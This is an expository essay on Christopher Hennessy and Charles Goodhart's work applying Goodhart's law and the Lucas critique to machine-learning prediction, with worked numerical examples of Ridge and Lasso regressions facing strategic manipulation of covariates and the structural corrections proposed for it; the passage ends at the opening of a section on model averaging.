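# Christopher Hennessy on Goodhart's law, the Lucas critique and machine-learning prediction

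## Background: Goodhart's law, the Lucas critique and Hennessy's case for structural models

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once an authority relies on it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975, about the link between money and national income, and other social scientists later adopted it. Christopher Hennessy, a finance professor at London Business School, and Goodhart applied the law to machine learning in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023). They study a statistician who fits a prediction model to data from people who had no reason to manipulate it, then uses the published model to judge people who do. They can calculate the resulting prediction errors, and modelling the incentive to manipulate can correct them.

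This stems from an older dispute in economics over whether past data can predict how people will behave under a new rule. The American economist Robert Lucas made the classic sceptical argument in 1976, and Hennessy published several papers on a modern version of it before turning to machine learning.

### Goodhart's law in British monetary policy

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when economists disagreed sharply about whether they could roughly predict the demand for money, the amount people and firms want to hold, from national income and interest rates. The Bank assigned him to estimate the relationship. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that it looked stable for both narrow money (M1) and broad money (£M3), which includes interest-bearing deposits.

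The Bank used that estimate to argue for reform. British governments had controlled bank lending directly, almost continuously, since 1939. If higher interest rates reliably reduced the demand for money, they could replace these controls, which ended in 1971 under a scheme called Competition and Credit Control. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, the 1975 paper reprinted as Goodhart (1984), Goodhart described the experience that followed as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Bank lending and broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain, even though interest rates reached 13% in the autumn of 1973. Goodhart's equation for broad money had failed within a couple of years of being estimated, although the equation for M1 held up.

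Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the reform itself. Banks were now free to compete, and they raised their rates on large deposits so much that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Broad money was growing for a reason that had little precedent in the data used to estimate the equation.

He also noticed that money-demand equations performed badly in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money the central bank had chosen as its guide. He turned this into a joke in a footnote at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short encyclopedia-style entry, Goodhart calls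 the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. He also grants that the oil shock, the jump in inflation and the property boom and bust would have weakened these relationships anyway. The evidence for the law as he first stated it was therefore that the chosen measures broke down worst, which is suggestive but falls far short of explaining why they did.

### The Lucas critique

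Lucas offered an explanation in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), which criticised the large statistical models economists used to compare government policies. Economists estimated from past data how consumption, investment and prices responded to taxes, incomes and other variables, then used the equations to predict the effects of a hypothetical policy. This procedure makes sense only if the estimated responses stay the same when policy changes, and Lucas argued that in general they will not. The equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on their expectations, and a new policy regime (the rule by which the authorities act) gives people reason to expect something else.

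Lucas praised the models' short-run forecasts and did not think the models were badly estimated, but he said that their forecasting success had no bearing on whether they could evaluate a policy. He set aside the gap between estimated and true coefficients and focused on how the true coefficients differ before and after a policy change. No amount of data from the old regime will remove that difference.

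His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for output to be high and unemployment low when inflation is high. In Lucas's account, producers see the prices of their own products but have to guess the general price level. When the price of a product rises, customers may want more of it, in which case its producer should make more, or all prices may be rising, in which case he should not. Producers can't tell which, so they increase production, but by less than they would if they were sure demand had grown. Inflation therefore raises output only when it is unexpected.

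For example, suppose that producers expect inflation of 2% and that each percentage point of surprise inflation adds half a percent to output. Output will then be 1% above trend in years with 4% inflation and 1% below trend in years with no inflation. A statistician will find a dependable slope of one half. A government that thinks it can pick any point on this line will choose 4% inflation permanently, hoping to keep output 1% above trend. But once producers expect 4% inflation, it no longer surprises them, and output returns to trend. The slope is still one half, but the whole line has shifted down. If the government also makes inflation more erratic, producers will attribute more of any price rise to general inflation, and the slope will shrink as well.

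Goodhart says that his law "encapsulates the core of the Lucas critique", because when the means of control change, the people being controlled change what they do. Lucas's argument covers any change of policy rule that alters people's decisions, whether or not the authorities are using a statistic to guide policy. Goodhart's law concerns the failure of a regularity that the authorities have begun to use for control. Lucas's examples do not include officials who have set a target. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart claims that his version is more general in this respect, because such officials want to be seen to hit the target and may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation to claim success.

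The British episode arguably fits the Lucas critique better than Goodhart's law. By Goodhart's own account, the equation for broad money broke down because the rules for banks changed, and that would have happened whether or not the Bank was watching £M3. Only the pattern across countries is specific to Goodhart's law.

### From structural models to machine learning

A reduced-form model, such as a regression of output on inflation, describes observed statistical relationships without representing the choices that produce them. A structural model specifies people's aims, costs and information, so an economist can work out what they will do under a new rule. Lucas's account of the puzzled producer is structural, which is why it can predict what happens when 4% inflation becomes normal and the regression cannot.

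Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, applied the argument to machine learning, which he regards as very flexible reduced-form statistics. He is an economist at the University of Pennsylvania who uses machine learning in his own research, and his example is his own flights from Philadelphia to Boston. With enough data, an airline's algorithm can estimate how sensitive passengers like him are to the price of a business-class seat. Then the airline tightens its rules for free upgrades, which shuts out commuters who fly often on cheap tickets. A traveller with a few expensive transatlantic trips now faces less competition for an upgrade, so he is more willing to buy economy and hope for one, and he becomes more sensitive to the business-class price. The airline cannot tell how much more sensitive from data collected before the change.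 To estimate that, he says, it needs an economic model that includes things the upgrade policy does not affect, such as his aversion to risk.

The airline could experiment, and Fernández-Villaverde partly accepts this reply. He grants that machine learning is useful for judging policies where experimental data exist, and that it can help to estimate structural models. But an airline that keeps changing its upgrade rules will annoy its customers, and a central bank cannot move interest rates just to see what happens. Small trials also miss effects that appear only at scale. A trial with a few thousand pupils can show whether a charter school helps them, but it will reveal little about how house prices or teachers' pay would change if every child in the city could attend one.

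Hennessy and Goodhart work with penalised regressions, which are among the simplest tools of machine learning. A regression predicts an outcome, such as whether a firm will default, from covariates, which are inputs such as the firm's debt ratio. It multiplies each covariate by a number called a slope, then sums the results and a constant called the intercept. The statistician chooses the slopes and intercept that best fit the training data, a set of past cases with known covariates and outcomes. With many covariates and few cases, the best fit captures chance patterns in the sample and predicts new cases badly. Penalised regressions reduce this problem by limiting the size of the slopes. Ridge regression caps the sum of their squares and Lasso regression caps the sum of their absolute values, so slopes of 3 and −4 count as 25 towards the Ridge limit and 7 towards the Lasso limit. Either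 cap biases the slopes towards zero but makes them vary less from sample to sample, and a well-chosen cap lowers the mean squared prediction error, which is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome.

The 2023 paper mentions Lucas only once, when it discusses Fernández-Villaverde. Hennessy and Goodhart list three challenges that Fernández-Villaverde raises for machine learning: its need for large amounts of data, the difficulty of getting people to reveal information truthfully, and the Lucas critique. On the Lucas critique, they quote the version of Fernández-Villaverde's article published in 2021, where he writes that a change in policy "renders previous observations useless, unless we have a structural model". They describe their own article as "an illustration of how this prescription can be made operational in ML". They do not discuss Lucas's examples or his account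 of expectations.

The rest of the parallel follows from their model, although they do not spell it out. The published prediction rule corresponds to the policy. How far a person shifts a covariate depends on the slopes in that rule, so it changes whenever the rule does. The manipulation cost, which the person bears to shift the covariate, does not change. A statistician who knows this cost can therefore work out the shift under any rule she might publish, much as Lucas could work out output under any steady rate of inflation. But the case is much narrower than his. The relation between true covariates and outcomes is the same for the old and new groups, and only the reported covariates change. People in the model also live for a single period, so they have no future policy to form expectations about.

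Fernández-Villaverde thought that planners face a problem harder to overcome than the Lucas critique, because the information they need is scattered among people who have no incentive to disclose it. Hennessy and Goodhart work around this problem without trying to make people honest. They work out how people will misreport and adjust the model's coefficients to cancel the effect.

Hennessy and Goodhart also briefly cite John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), Kay and King warn that big data makes it more tempting to calculate future probabilities from records of the past, which they think is unjustified. Hennessy and Goodhart offer their model as a "simple formal articulation of such dangers", but it captures only one, which is mild by the book's standards. In the model, the old data remain perfectly good once the statistician has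 allowed for manipulation, whereas Kay and King doubt that historical data can ever give the probabilities of future events.

### Hennessy on natural experiments

Hennessy's earlier work is mainly about the expectations that the 2023 model leaves out. He received his doctorate from Princeton in 2001, spent seven years on the Berkeley faculty, and moved to London Business School in 2008. His curriculum vitae lists a 2014 essay called *Model Before Measurement*, a title that could also describe the approach of his later papers.

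Those papers concern natural experiments, which are events such as a tax reform that affects some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to the firms' prospects. Economists can treat such events much like randomised trials. In *Natural Experiment Policy Evaluation*, Hennessy and Strebulaev (2015) tested a view held by many economists, that the difference in outcomes measures the causal effect if the assignment is as good as random. They used an artificial economy with perfectly random policy changes and a known true causal effect, which they define as the response to an unexpected change that everybody believes to be permanent. The effect that a researcher would measure in this economy generally differed from the true one.

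The reason is that a machine lasts for years, so a firm deciding whether to buy one considers the taxes it expects to pay over the machine's whole life, not just today's rate. Suppose a tax break adds £1 a year to the return on a machine, and the interest rate and wear and tear together come to 20% a year. A permanent break is then worth £1 divided by 0.20, or £5 per machine. Now suppose the break comes and goes, with a 10% chance each year of a switch in either direction. Firms that have the break expect to lose it, and firms without it expect to get it. The difference in value between having the break and not having it falls to £1 divided by 0.40 (the 20% plus the two switching rates), or £2.50. In Hennessy and Strebulaev's model, investment moves in proportion to this value, so a researcher who compares investment before and after a switch will find half the causal effect, even if the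 timing is random.

Hennessy and Strebulaev (2020) report in *Beyond Random Assignment*, the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, that the understatement exceeds 50% under plausible parameters. The figure holds for particular kinds of shock to profits, including shocks that switch between two values and shocks that are unexpected but temporary. With other kinds, the measured response can be too large or have the wrong sign. In an example from the 2015 paper, firms expect a very generous tax allowance for depreciation and have been investing heavily because of it. The legislature then passes a moderately generous one, and investment falls even though the allowance has gone up. The measured response equals the causal effect when the expected change in policy is zero, because firms then value their capital as if the current policy would last for ever.

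Lucas had made a related calculation about tax credits for buying equipment, with the opposite result. A credit that firms know to be temporary could stimulate up to about seven times as much investment as a permanent one, because firms hurry to buy before it lapses. He concluded that estimates made under one policy process do not carry over to another. Hennessy and Strebulaev add that they may not carry over from one change to the next within the same process. They also question the common view that a country with many tax changes is a good place to study their effects, because firms there expect more changes, which often pushes the measured response further from the causal effect. The researcher can end up with a biased estimate that looks reliable because its margin of error is small.

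In *Learning, parameter drift, and the credibility revolution*, Hennessy and Livdan (2021) drop the assumption that firms know how policy is made and let them learn from each policy change. Firms then respond differently to identical tax cuts at different dates, and a cut can reduce investment if firms take it as a sign that future cuts will be less generous.

These results are theoretical and come from models with convenient forms for profits and costs. Economists who favour natural experiments have a serious answer to them. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, who in 2010 credited such research designs with a "credibility revolution", want estimates that can be interpreted without relying heavily on a model. Hennessy and Livdan report the objection that structural corrections require strong assumptions about how policy changes are generated, a process researchers are often unsure about.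 A researcher can at least use the history of a reform to argue that its timing was accidental. It is much harder to establish what firms at the time expected the tax code to look like five years later, and a structural model that assumes the wrong expectations will give a precise but wrong answer.

Hennessy and Livdan reply that if researchers do not know how policy is made, firms probably do not know either, and the meaning of a measured response will depend on the firms' beliefs whether or not anyone writes those beliefs down. They seem right that structural work at least makes its assumptions explicit, but stating an assumption does not make it any easier to check. On their own account, a researcher who wants to correct a measured response must correctly specify the possible policy processes, the probability of each before the reform, and the revised probabilities afterwards. Hennessy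 and Goodhart's 2023 model requires less, but it still assumes that the statistician knows what it costs people to manipulate each covariate.

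## How a model trained on clean data fails once people respond to it

Hennessy and Goodhart set up a game between a statistician and two groups of people. The past cohort's data are clean because no decision depended on these people's covariates, so they had no reason to manipulate them. The statistician sees their true covariates and their outcomes, fits a linear model with a Ridge or Lasso limit on the slopes, and publishes it. Members of the future cohort read the model and then report their covariates. The statistician cannot see their true values, so she must predict each person's outcome from the reports.

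Publication is a realistic assumption in some markets. In *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, a follow-up paper on loans, Gamba and Hennessy (2024) quote the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac, which says that lenders must be able to trace and explain the effect of each variable where regulators scrutinise credit scores.

In both cohorts, the same equation produces the outcome by multiplying each true covariate by its weight, summing the results and adding random noise. Manipulation changes the reported covariate but not the outcome. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give the example of a family who discover that a model predicts a student's success partly from the number of books at home. The family can buy books to raise the prediction, but in Hennessy and Goodhart's game this would not make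 the student more successful. The survey also describes a case that the game excludes, in which the prediction changes the outcome. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

### How far people shift a covariate

Each member of the future cohort wants the highest predicted outcome, net of what it costs to manipulate the covariates. Hennessy and Goodhart begin with an absolute cost, which depends only on the size of the shift:

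cost = (c/γ)|a|^γ

Here a is the shift, c scales the cost, and γ, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply the cost rises as the shift grows. If the published slope b is positive, a shift of a raises the prediction by b × a. People therefore increase the shift until a little more would cost as much as it gains. At the margin the gain is b and the cost is c × a^(γ−1). Setting these equal gives the best response:

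a = (b/c)^(1/(γ−1))

With quadratic costs (γ = 2), this simplifies to b/c. If the slope is negative, people shift the covariate down by the same formula, using the slope's absolute value. Everyone manipulates at least a little, because the cost of the first small shift is almost zero. The person's true covariate does not appear in the formula, so everyone shifts by the same amount.

If the statistician doubles the slope, people with quadratic costs double their shift, although c and γ have not changed. Data from the past cohort do not show this response, because the policy at that time did not depend on people's covariates.

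### The bias in a naive prediction

A naive prediction applies the clean-data coefficients to the new reports. Suppose the fitted model has an intercept of 5 and slopes of 2 and 1, costs are quadratic with c = 10 for both covariates, and a person's true covariates are 3 and 4. On clean data the model would predict 5 + (2 × 3) + (1 × 4) = 15. But this person raises the first covariate by 2/10 = 0.2 and the second by 1/10 = 0.1, and reports 3.2 and 4.1. The naive prediction is then 5 + (2 × 3.2) + (1 × 4.1) = 15.5.

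The extra 0.5 is the Goodhart bias. Under quadratic costs, each covariate contributes its slope times its shift, or b²/c, so the total is the sum of squared slopes divided by c, or (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5. The two shifts cost the person 5 × 0.2² = 0.20 and 5 × 0.1² = 0.05, or 0.25 in all, which leaves a net gain of 0.25.

Hennessy and Goodhart's Lemma 1 gives the bias for any steepness. Each covariate adds (1/c)^(1/(γ−1)) × |b|^(γ/(γ−1)), and each person's total spending is the bias divided by γ. The covariates' contributions never cancel out, because people shift a covariate down when its slope is negative, which also raises the prediction. A model with many covariates therefore gives people many ways to push their predictions up.

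The example has the same structure as Lucas's Phillips curve, because the relation the statistician would find in the reported data depends on the rule she has announced. If outcomes follow the fitted equation on average, the relation between true covariates and outcomes still has an intercept of 5. Among people responding to the published model, however, the relation between reported covariates and outcomes has the same slopes but an intercept of 4.5. If she had published slopes of 4 and 2 instead, people would have shifted their reports twice as far, and the intercept would have been 4.

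Gamba and Hennessy show the same instability in credit scoring. They suppose that a lender publishes a model estimated on clean data, then re-estimates it using data from borrowers who have responded to it. If the covariate predicted repayment in the clean data, the new intercept, the new slope or both are lower. If it did not, its slope was zero, so borrowers had no reason to manipulate it and the estimates do not change.

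The harm from the bias depends on how the statistician uses the predictions. Under absolute costs, everyone's prediction rises by the same 0.5, so their ranking stays the same. A lender who funds the 100 best applicants will still choose the same 100, but one who funds everyone above 15.2 will wrongly accept the person in the example.

### Why tighter penalties reduce the bias

Ridge regression limits the sum of squared slopes, and under quadratic costs that sum also determines the Goodhart bias. By Hennessy and Goodhart's Proposition 1, if every covariate has the same c and the Ridge limit binds, the bias equals the limit divided by c. In the example the limit is 5 and the bias is 0.5. Tightening the limit to 2.5 would halve the bias, even if the statistician only meant to stop the model from fitting chance patterns.

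The connection with Lasso appears when costs become extremely steep. With c = 1 and a very large γ, a shift of less than one unit costs almost nothing and a shift of more than one unit is ruinously expensive. People then shift every covariate that has a non-zero slope by about one unit, whether the slope is large or small. Each covariate adds its absolute slope to the bias, and the total is the quantity that Lasso limits. For slopes of 2 and 1, Lemma 1 gives these values:

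| γ | Shift in first covariate | Shift in second covariate | Goodhart bias | Spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 3.83 | 1.28 |
| 11 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 3.14 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 3.01 | 0.03 |

The bias approaches 3, the sum of the absolute slopes, while spending approaches zero. "Steep" is slightly misleading here, since people can manipulate a covariate by up to one unit almost for free. The one-unit barrier comes from the cost formula and depends on the units of measurement, so if a covariate is income, it matters a good deal whether the unit is a pound or a thousand pounds.

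The Ridge result is easier to apply, but it needs every covariate to be equally hard to manipulate. Suppose c stays at 10 for the first covariate and falls to 1 for the second. The bias rises from 0.5 to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, although the sum of squared slopes is still 5. Ridge would penalize a slope of 1 equally on either covariate. Real covariates do seem to differ in this way. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured the difference among phone users in Kenya and found that outgoing communications were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. Hennessy and Goodhart reasonably call tighter limits only a "rough method" of reducing the bias.

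### Why clean data cannot reveal the bias

A statistician normally chooses the Ridge or Lasso limit that gives the lowest mean squared prediction error. Hennessy and Goodhart split this error, measured against the expected outcome, into three parts for the future cohort:

error = error without manipulation + 2 × bias × average clean error + bias²

The "average clean error" is how far the model's predictions would be too high or too low on average if nobody manipulated. It should be close to zero when the cohorts are alike, because Ridge and Lasso leave the intercept free to match the average outcome. In that case, manipulation adds roughly the square of the bias, which is 0.25 in the example.

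The usual tuning minimises only the first part, so it ignores that a tighter limit reduces manipulation. Suppose that without manipulation a Ridge limit of 5 would give an error of 1.00 and a limit of 2.5 would give 1.10. The statistician picks the limit of 5. With c = 10, however, manipulation adds 0.25 to the first error and only 0.06 to the second, so once people respond to the model, the limit she picked gives a larger total error than the tighter one, 1.25 compared with 1.16.

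Cross-validation, the standard way of choosing the limit, misses the error that manipulation causes. She splits the clean data into several parts, fits the model on all but one, tests it on the part she left out, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. This protects her against fitting chance patterns, because each test uses people the model has not seen. But those people also had no reason to manipulate, so their shifts are zero and the test estimates only the first part of the error. A larger clean sample would only make that estimate more precise.

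The abstract on London Business School's repository page includes the sentence "Standard cross-validation fails to detect Goodhart bias." The published abstract omits it, but the claim follows from the decomposition.

It also holds well beyond linear models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, study any setting in which using a model changes the data it is later applied to. They split a new model's eventual error into its error on existing data and the change in error caused by its use. Validation on existing data can estimate only the first part. In the numerical example above, the second part is the extra 0.25.

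Statisticians already knew that cross-validation can mislead when the new population differs from the old one. In *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, Xu and Tibshirani (2022) fitted a Lasso model to 100 simulated cases with 50 covariates, then predicted new cases, varying the spread of their covariates. Cross-validation estimated the prediction error well when the spread stayed the same but badly when it changed. They could improve the estimate by using the new cases' covariates, even without knowing the outcomes.

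That remedy works only if a given covariate value means the same thing in both groups, and manipulation breaks this condition. In the example, a report of 3.2 used to come from someone whose true value was 3.2 and now comes from someone whose true value is 3. Björkegren and colleagues draw the same distinction between ordinary covariate shift and gaming. The statistician might notice that the average report had risen by 0.2, but couldn't tell manipulation from real improvement until the outcomes came in.

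Wenli Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, explicitly treats the problem as a form of the Lucas critique. Xu trained neural networks on data from simulated economies and tested them under policy rules absent from the training data, arguing that a test on more data from the old regime "measures the wrong thing". Where a new rule pushed the economy into unfamiliar conditions, training the same networks on simulations that covered other rules reduced their error by a factor of 10 to 280. The test favoured structural modelling, because the same model generated the extra data and served as the test economy. But the networks and the sample size were the same in both cases, which suggests that the original failure came from the lack of other regimes in the training data.

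### When costs depend on the relative size of the shift

An absolute cost describes some kinds of manipulation poorly. Adding £1 million to reported profit is probably easier to hide in a firm that earns £100 million than in one that earns £2 million. Hennessy and Goodhart suggest that a relative cost may be more reasonable in settings such as financial statements. Their relative cost is (c/γ)|a/x|^γ × x, where x is the true covariate and must be positive.

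With quadratic costs, the best shift is now (b/c) × x, a fixed percentage of each covariate's true value. The person in the example raises the first covariate by 20%, from 3 to 3.6, and the second by 10%, from 4 to 4.4, at a total cost of 0.8. The naive prediction is 5 + 7.2 + 4.4 = 16.6, 1.6 too high. This bias is larger than the earlier 0.5 only because both covariates are above 1. Since c = 10 means something different in each cost formula, the two biases do not show that relative costs are worse in general.

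More importantly, the bias now grows with the true covariates and differs from person to person. Suppose a second person has covariates of 1 and 8.2. The clean model predicts 15.2 for this person and 15 for the first. After manipulation, the second person's prediction is 16.42, below the first person's 16.6. The naive model now ranks them in the wrong order, so a lender who funds only the best applicants can no longer ignore the bias.

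No standard penalty matches this bias, in which each squared slope is weighted in proportion to the person's own covariate. Ridge gives every squared slope the same weight for everyone. A statistician could weight the squared slopes by the average size of each covariate. Her limit would then track the average bias, but it would not account for differences between people. Tighter limits still help, because smaller slopes give everyone less reason to manipulate.

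The relation between reports and outcomes also changes. Its intercept stays at 5, but its slopes fall from 2 and 1 to about 1.67 and 0.91, because each reported unit now represents less than one true unit. Lucas's Phillips curve also became flatter when inflation grew more erratic, though for a different reason.

How much people manipulate depends on the benefits as well as the costs. Hennessy and Goodhart assume that every extra point of predicted outcome is worth the same to everyone. Gamba and Hennessy assume instead that borrowers want a lower interest rate, which falls quickly as a poor credit score improves and barely moves once the score is good. In their main models, borrowers with higher true covariates therefore manipulate less, even when the cost is absolute. This is the opposite of the pattern under relative costs. The statistician cannot learn from the clean data which pattern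 to expect, because the data record neither what manipulation costs people nor what they gain from it.

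## How the structural correction works and what it assumes

Hennessy and Goodhart correct the bias by making the clean data look like the data the statistician will receive once her model is public. Because she knows what manipulation costs, she can calculate what each person in the past cohort would have reported under any model. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Fix a candidate intercept and candidate slopes.
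2. Replace each true covariate in the clean data with the value that person would have reported when facing those slopes. Leave the outcomes as they are.
3. Measure how well the candidate predicts the outcomes from the altered covariates, add any Ridge or Lasso penalty, and choose the candidate with the lowest total.

Suppose someone in the clean data has covariates of 3 and 4, and manipulation has an absolute quadratic cost with c = 10. To test slopes of 2 and 1, the statistician changes these values to 3.2 and 4.1. To test slopes of 4 and 2, she goes back to the true values and changes them to 3.4 and 4.2. She therefore evaluates each pair of slopes on the data it would produce, whereas in an ordinary regression she would evaluate every pair on the same data.

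The second step addresses the Lucas critique by recomputing people's responses to each new policy, as Fernández-Villaverde said a structural model must. Xu describes a similar advantage in models of whole economies, which can generate data for policy regimes that history never produced. But people in those models look ahead, so their behaviour depends on the entire future rule, and the economist must re-solve the model for each rule. The people in Hennessy and Goodhart's model do not look ahead, so a single formula gives their response.

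Björkegren and colleagues had already built the same calculation into an estimator for absolute quadratic costs, in a working paper that first appeared in 2018. Hennessy and Goodhart add explicit formulas for the corrected coefficients and extend the method to relative costs and to costs of any steepness.

The algorithm does not make people report honestly. Computer scientists have designed "strategyproof" regressions, in which people cannot gain by misreporting their data. *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (2020) notes that most practical methods lack this property. It studies the game that results when people with competing interests distort the data used to fit a model. For a class of methods that includes Ridge and Lasso, the game always has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium of the kind the paper studies gives the same fitted model. A strategyproof method could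 produce that model from honest data. Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician already has honest training data, but the people she judges later may not report honestly.

Game theorists call the modeler a Stackelberg leader, a player who commits first and anticipates how others will respond. Hennessy and Goodhart call her published model manipulation-proof if its predictions from manipulated covariates equal the predictions the clean-data model would make from the true covariates. The term can mislead, because people still manipulate their covariates just as they did before.

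### Absolute costs lower the intercept

Under absolute quadratic costs, everyone facing a slope b shifts that covariate by b/c. If the statistician publishes an intercept B and slopes b₁ and b₂, a person with true covariates x₁ and x₂ receives this prediction:

B + b₁(x₁ + b₁/c) + b₂(x₂ + b₂/c) = [B + (b₁² + b₂²)/c] + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

The clean-data model predicts 5 + 2x₁ + x₂. The two predictions agree for everybody only if the slopes are still 2 and 1 and the bracket equals 5. With c = 10, the new intercept is 5 − (4 + 1)/10 = 4.5. The person with true covariates of 3 and 4 reports 3.2 and 4.1, and the prediction is 4.5 + 6.4 + 4.1 = 15, the same as on clean data.

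Under Proposition 2, the correction for any steepness keeps the slopes and lowers the intercept by the Goodhart bias. One step is enough because people gain from a shift only through the slopes, so changing the intercept leaves their behaviour the same as under the naive model.

The correction also fixes the tuning problem. Once the intercept absorbs the bias, the errors in the earlier example return to 1.00 for a Ridge limit of 5 and 1.10 for a limit of 2.5, so cross-validation on clean data picks the more accurate limit.

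### Relative costs lower the slopes

Under relative quadratic costs, people shift each covariate by b/c as a share of its true value, so a true x becomes a report of (1 + b/c)x. The covariate then adds b(1 + b/c)x to the prediction. A change to the intercept cannot cancel this for everyone, because people with larger covariates manipulate more. The statistician has to choose a new slope b that satisfies

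b + b²/c = old slope

With c = 10, the old slope of 2 falls to about 1.708 and the old slope of 1 to about 0.916. The intercept stays at 5. The first person in the earlier example now raises the first covariate by 17.1%, from 3 to 3.512, and the second by 9.2%, from 4 to 4.366. The prediction is 5 + (1.708 × 3.512) + (0.916 × 4.366), which is again 15. The second person, with covariates of 1 and 8.2, has a prediction of 15.2, so the correction also restores the right ranking.

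The equation in Proposition 4 allows for the change in behaviour that the correction itself causes. The statistician would miss this change if she only subtracted the bias she would have seen under the naive model. In this example, that would cut the first slope by 2²/10 = 0.4, to 1.6. But people manipulate less when the slope is 1.6 than when it is 2, so the covariate would count for only 1.6 + 0.256 = 1.856 per true unit.

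### When the slope equation fails

Hennessy and Goodhart mention that the equation may have no real solution or two real solutions, but they don't work out when. Under quadratic costs, both problems are most serious for negative slopes, where people understate the covariate. Suppose a lender predicts repayment partly from a firm's debt, and firms can hide debt at a relative cost set by c = 10. The table shows what happens as the lender publishes a steeper negative slope.

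| Published slope | Change in reported debt | Effective slope on true debt | Firm's spending per unit of true debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −20% | −1.6 | 0.20 |
| −5 | −50% | −2.5 | 1.25 |
| −8 | −80% | −1.6 | 3.20 |
| −10 | −100% | 0 | 5.00 |

Making the slope steeper penalises debt more until the slope reaches −5. Beyond that, firms hide so much debt that the effective slope shrinks, and at −10 they report none. A unit of true debt can therefore lower the prediction by at most 2.5 points (in general, c/4), so if the clean data give a slope of −3, no manipulation-proof model exists.

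The algorithm still gives an answer in that case because it selects the best available prediction even when no exact match exists, which makes it more robust than the formula in Proposition 4. With debt as the only covariate and no penalty, it would choose −5, the slope that gets closest to −3, but its predictions would still be too favorable to heavily indebted firms.

If the clean slope is −1.6, the lender has two solutions, −2 and −8. Both give identical predictions and satisfy the definition of a manipulation-proof model, but firms spend 16 times as much on hiding debt under the second. Positive clean slopes also have a second solution, but it is absurd. For a clean slope of 2, it is about −11.7, which would lead people to report negative values of a covariate that is always positive. A statistician should evidently take the solution closer to zero, though Hennessy and Goodhart do not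 state this rule.

### Where the penalty falls

In their 2021 working paper, Hennessy and Goodhart called the algorithm "proven manipulation-proof". The published article offers "an informal test", which checks whether the algorithm leads back to Propositions 2 and 4. It does for absolute costs, because the correction doesn't change the slopes, so the penalty on them stays the same, and neither Ridge nor Lasso penalises the intercept.

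For relative costs, Proposition 4 and the algorithm generally don't match exactly. Proposition 4 converts slopes that were already penalised on clean data, while the algorithm as written penalises the slopes the statistician will publish. Suppose there is one covariate, its unpenalised slope on clean data is 3, and the Ridge limit on the squared slope is 4. Under Proposition 4, she cuts the slope to 2 and then converts it to 1.708. Under the algorithm, she can publish a slope of 2. People respond to that slope by inflating their reports by 20%, so her model behaves like a clean-data model with a slope of 2.4.

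The algorithm therefore shrinks positive slopes too little and negative slopes too much by the standard of Proposition 4. The negative slopes shrink too much because their effective slopes are already smaller in size. For example, a published slope of −2 has an effective slope of only −1.6. A single new limit will not usually fix both errors. The two methods agree exactly if there is no penalty, or if the statistician applies the penalty to b + b²/c, which is the slope on true covariates implied by a published slope of b.

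Penalising the implied slopes makes sense if the penalty is meant to stop the model from fitting chance patterns, because those slopes determine how closely it follows the clean data. There is also a case for penalising the published slopes, since they determine how much people spend on manipulation. Hennessy and Goodhart do not discuss the choice.

### People still pay to manipulate

Under the naive model, the person in the running example incurred a manipulation cost of 0.25 and gained 0.5. Under the corrected model with absolute costs, the same person still incurs the 0.25 cost but gets a prediction of 15, the same as honest reports would have produced on clean data. Hennessy and Goodhart call such manipulation futile, which is true for the group but not for each individual. Anyone who reported honestly while the intercept was 4.5 would save 0.25 but get a prediction of 14.5, which is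 0.5 lower.

Gamba and Hennessy compare a similar outcome in their credit model to Jeremy Stein's 1989 theory of corporate earnings. In Stein's theory, managers secretly borrow at a cost to inflate reported earnings. Investors work out how much the earnings are likely to be inflated and still price the shares correctly, so the cost is wasted.

A statistician who wants only accurate predictions has no reason to care about this waste. Proposition 3 assumes that she uses Ridge regression and that everyone faces the same absolute costs, and compares her with a social planner who minimises a weighted sum of prediction error and manipulation costs. In the example, total spending per person is the Ridge limit divided by 2c. A limit of 5 gives an error of 1.00 and spending of 0.25, while a limit of 2.5 gives an error of 1.10 and spending of 0.125. The statistician prefers the limit of 5 because its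 error is lower, but a planner who weights error and spending equally prefers 2.5 because the total is 1.225 rather than 1.25.

The result does not depend on these numbers. At the penalty that minimises the error, a slight increase hardly affects accuracy but still reduces manipulation, so the planner always wants a stronger penalty. Hennessy and Goodhart prove this by assuming that the error is a convex function of the penalty, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere. That cannot be true, because the error levels off once the penalty has pushed every slope close to zero. But the conclusion holds without the assumption, since a weaker penalty than the statistician's would be no more accurate and would cause more manipulation, so the planner would never choose it.

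Björkegren and colleagues also observe that a firm may be content for everyone to spend effort on gaming a test when a social planner would not. Their estimator has an optional term for people's manipulation costs. A private lender may have little reason to use it, since borrowers bear those costs and including the term would make the lender's predictions less accurate.

### Averaging models reduces the waste

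Statisticians often average several models to get less variable predictions. In bagging, they draw random samples from the data with replacement, fit a model to each sample and average the predictions. They may also average predictions from different methods, such as Ridge and Lasso. For linear models, averaging the predictions is the same as averaging the coefficients.

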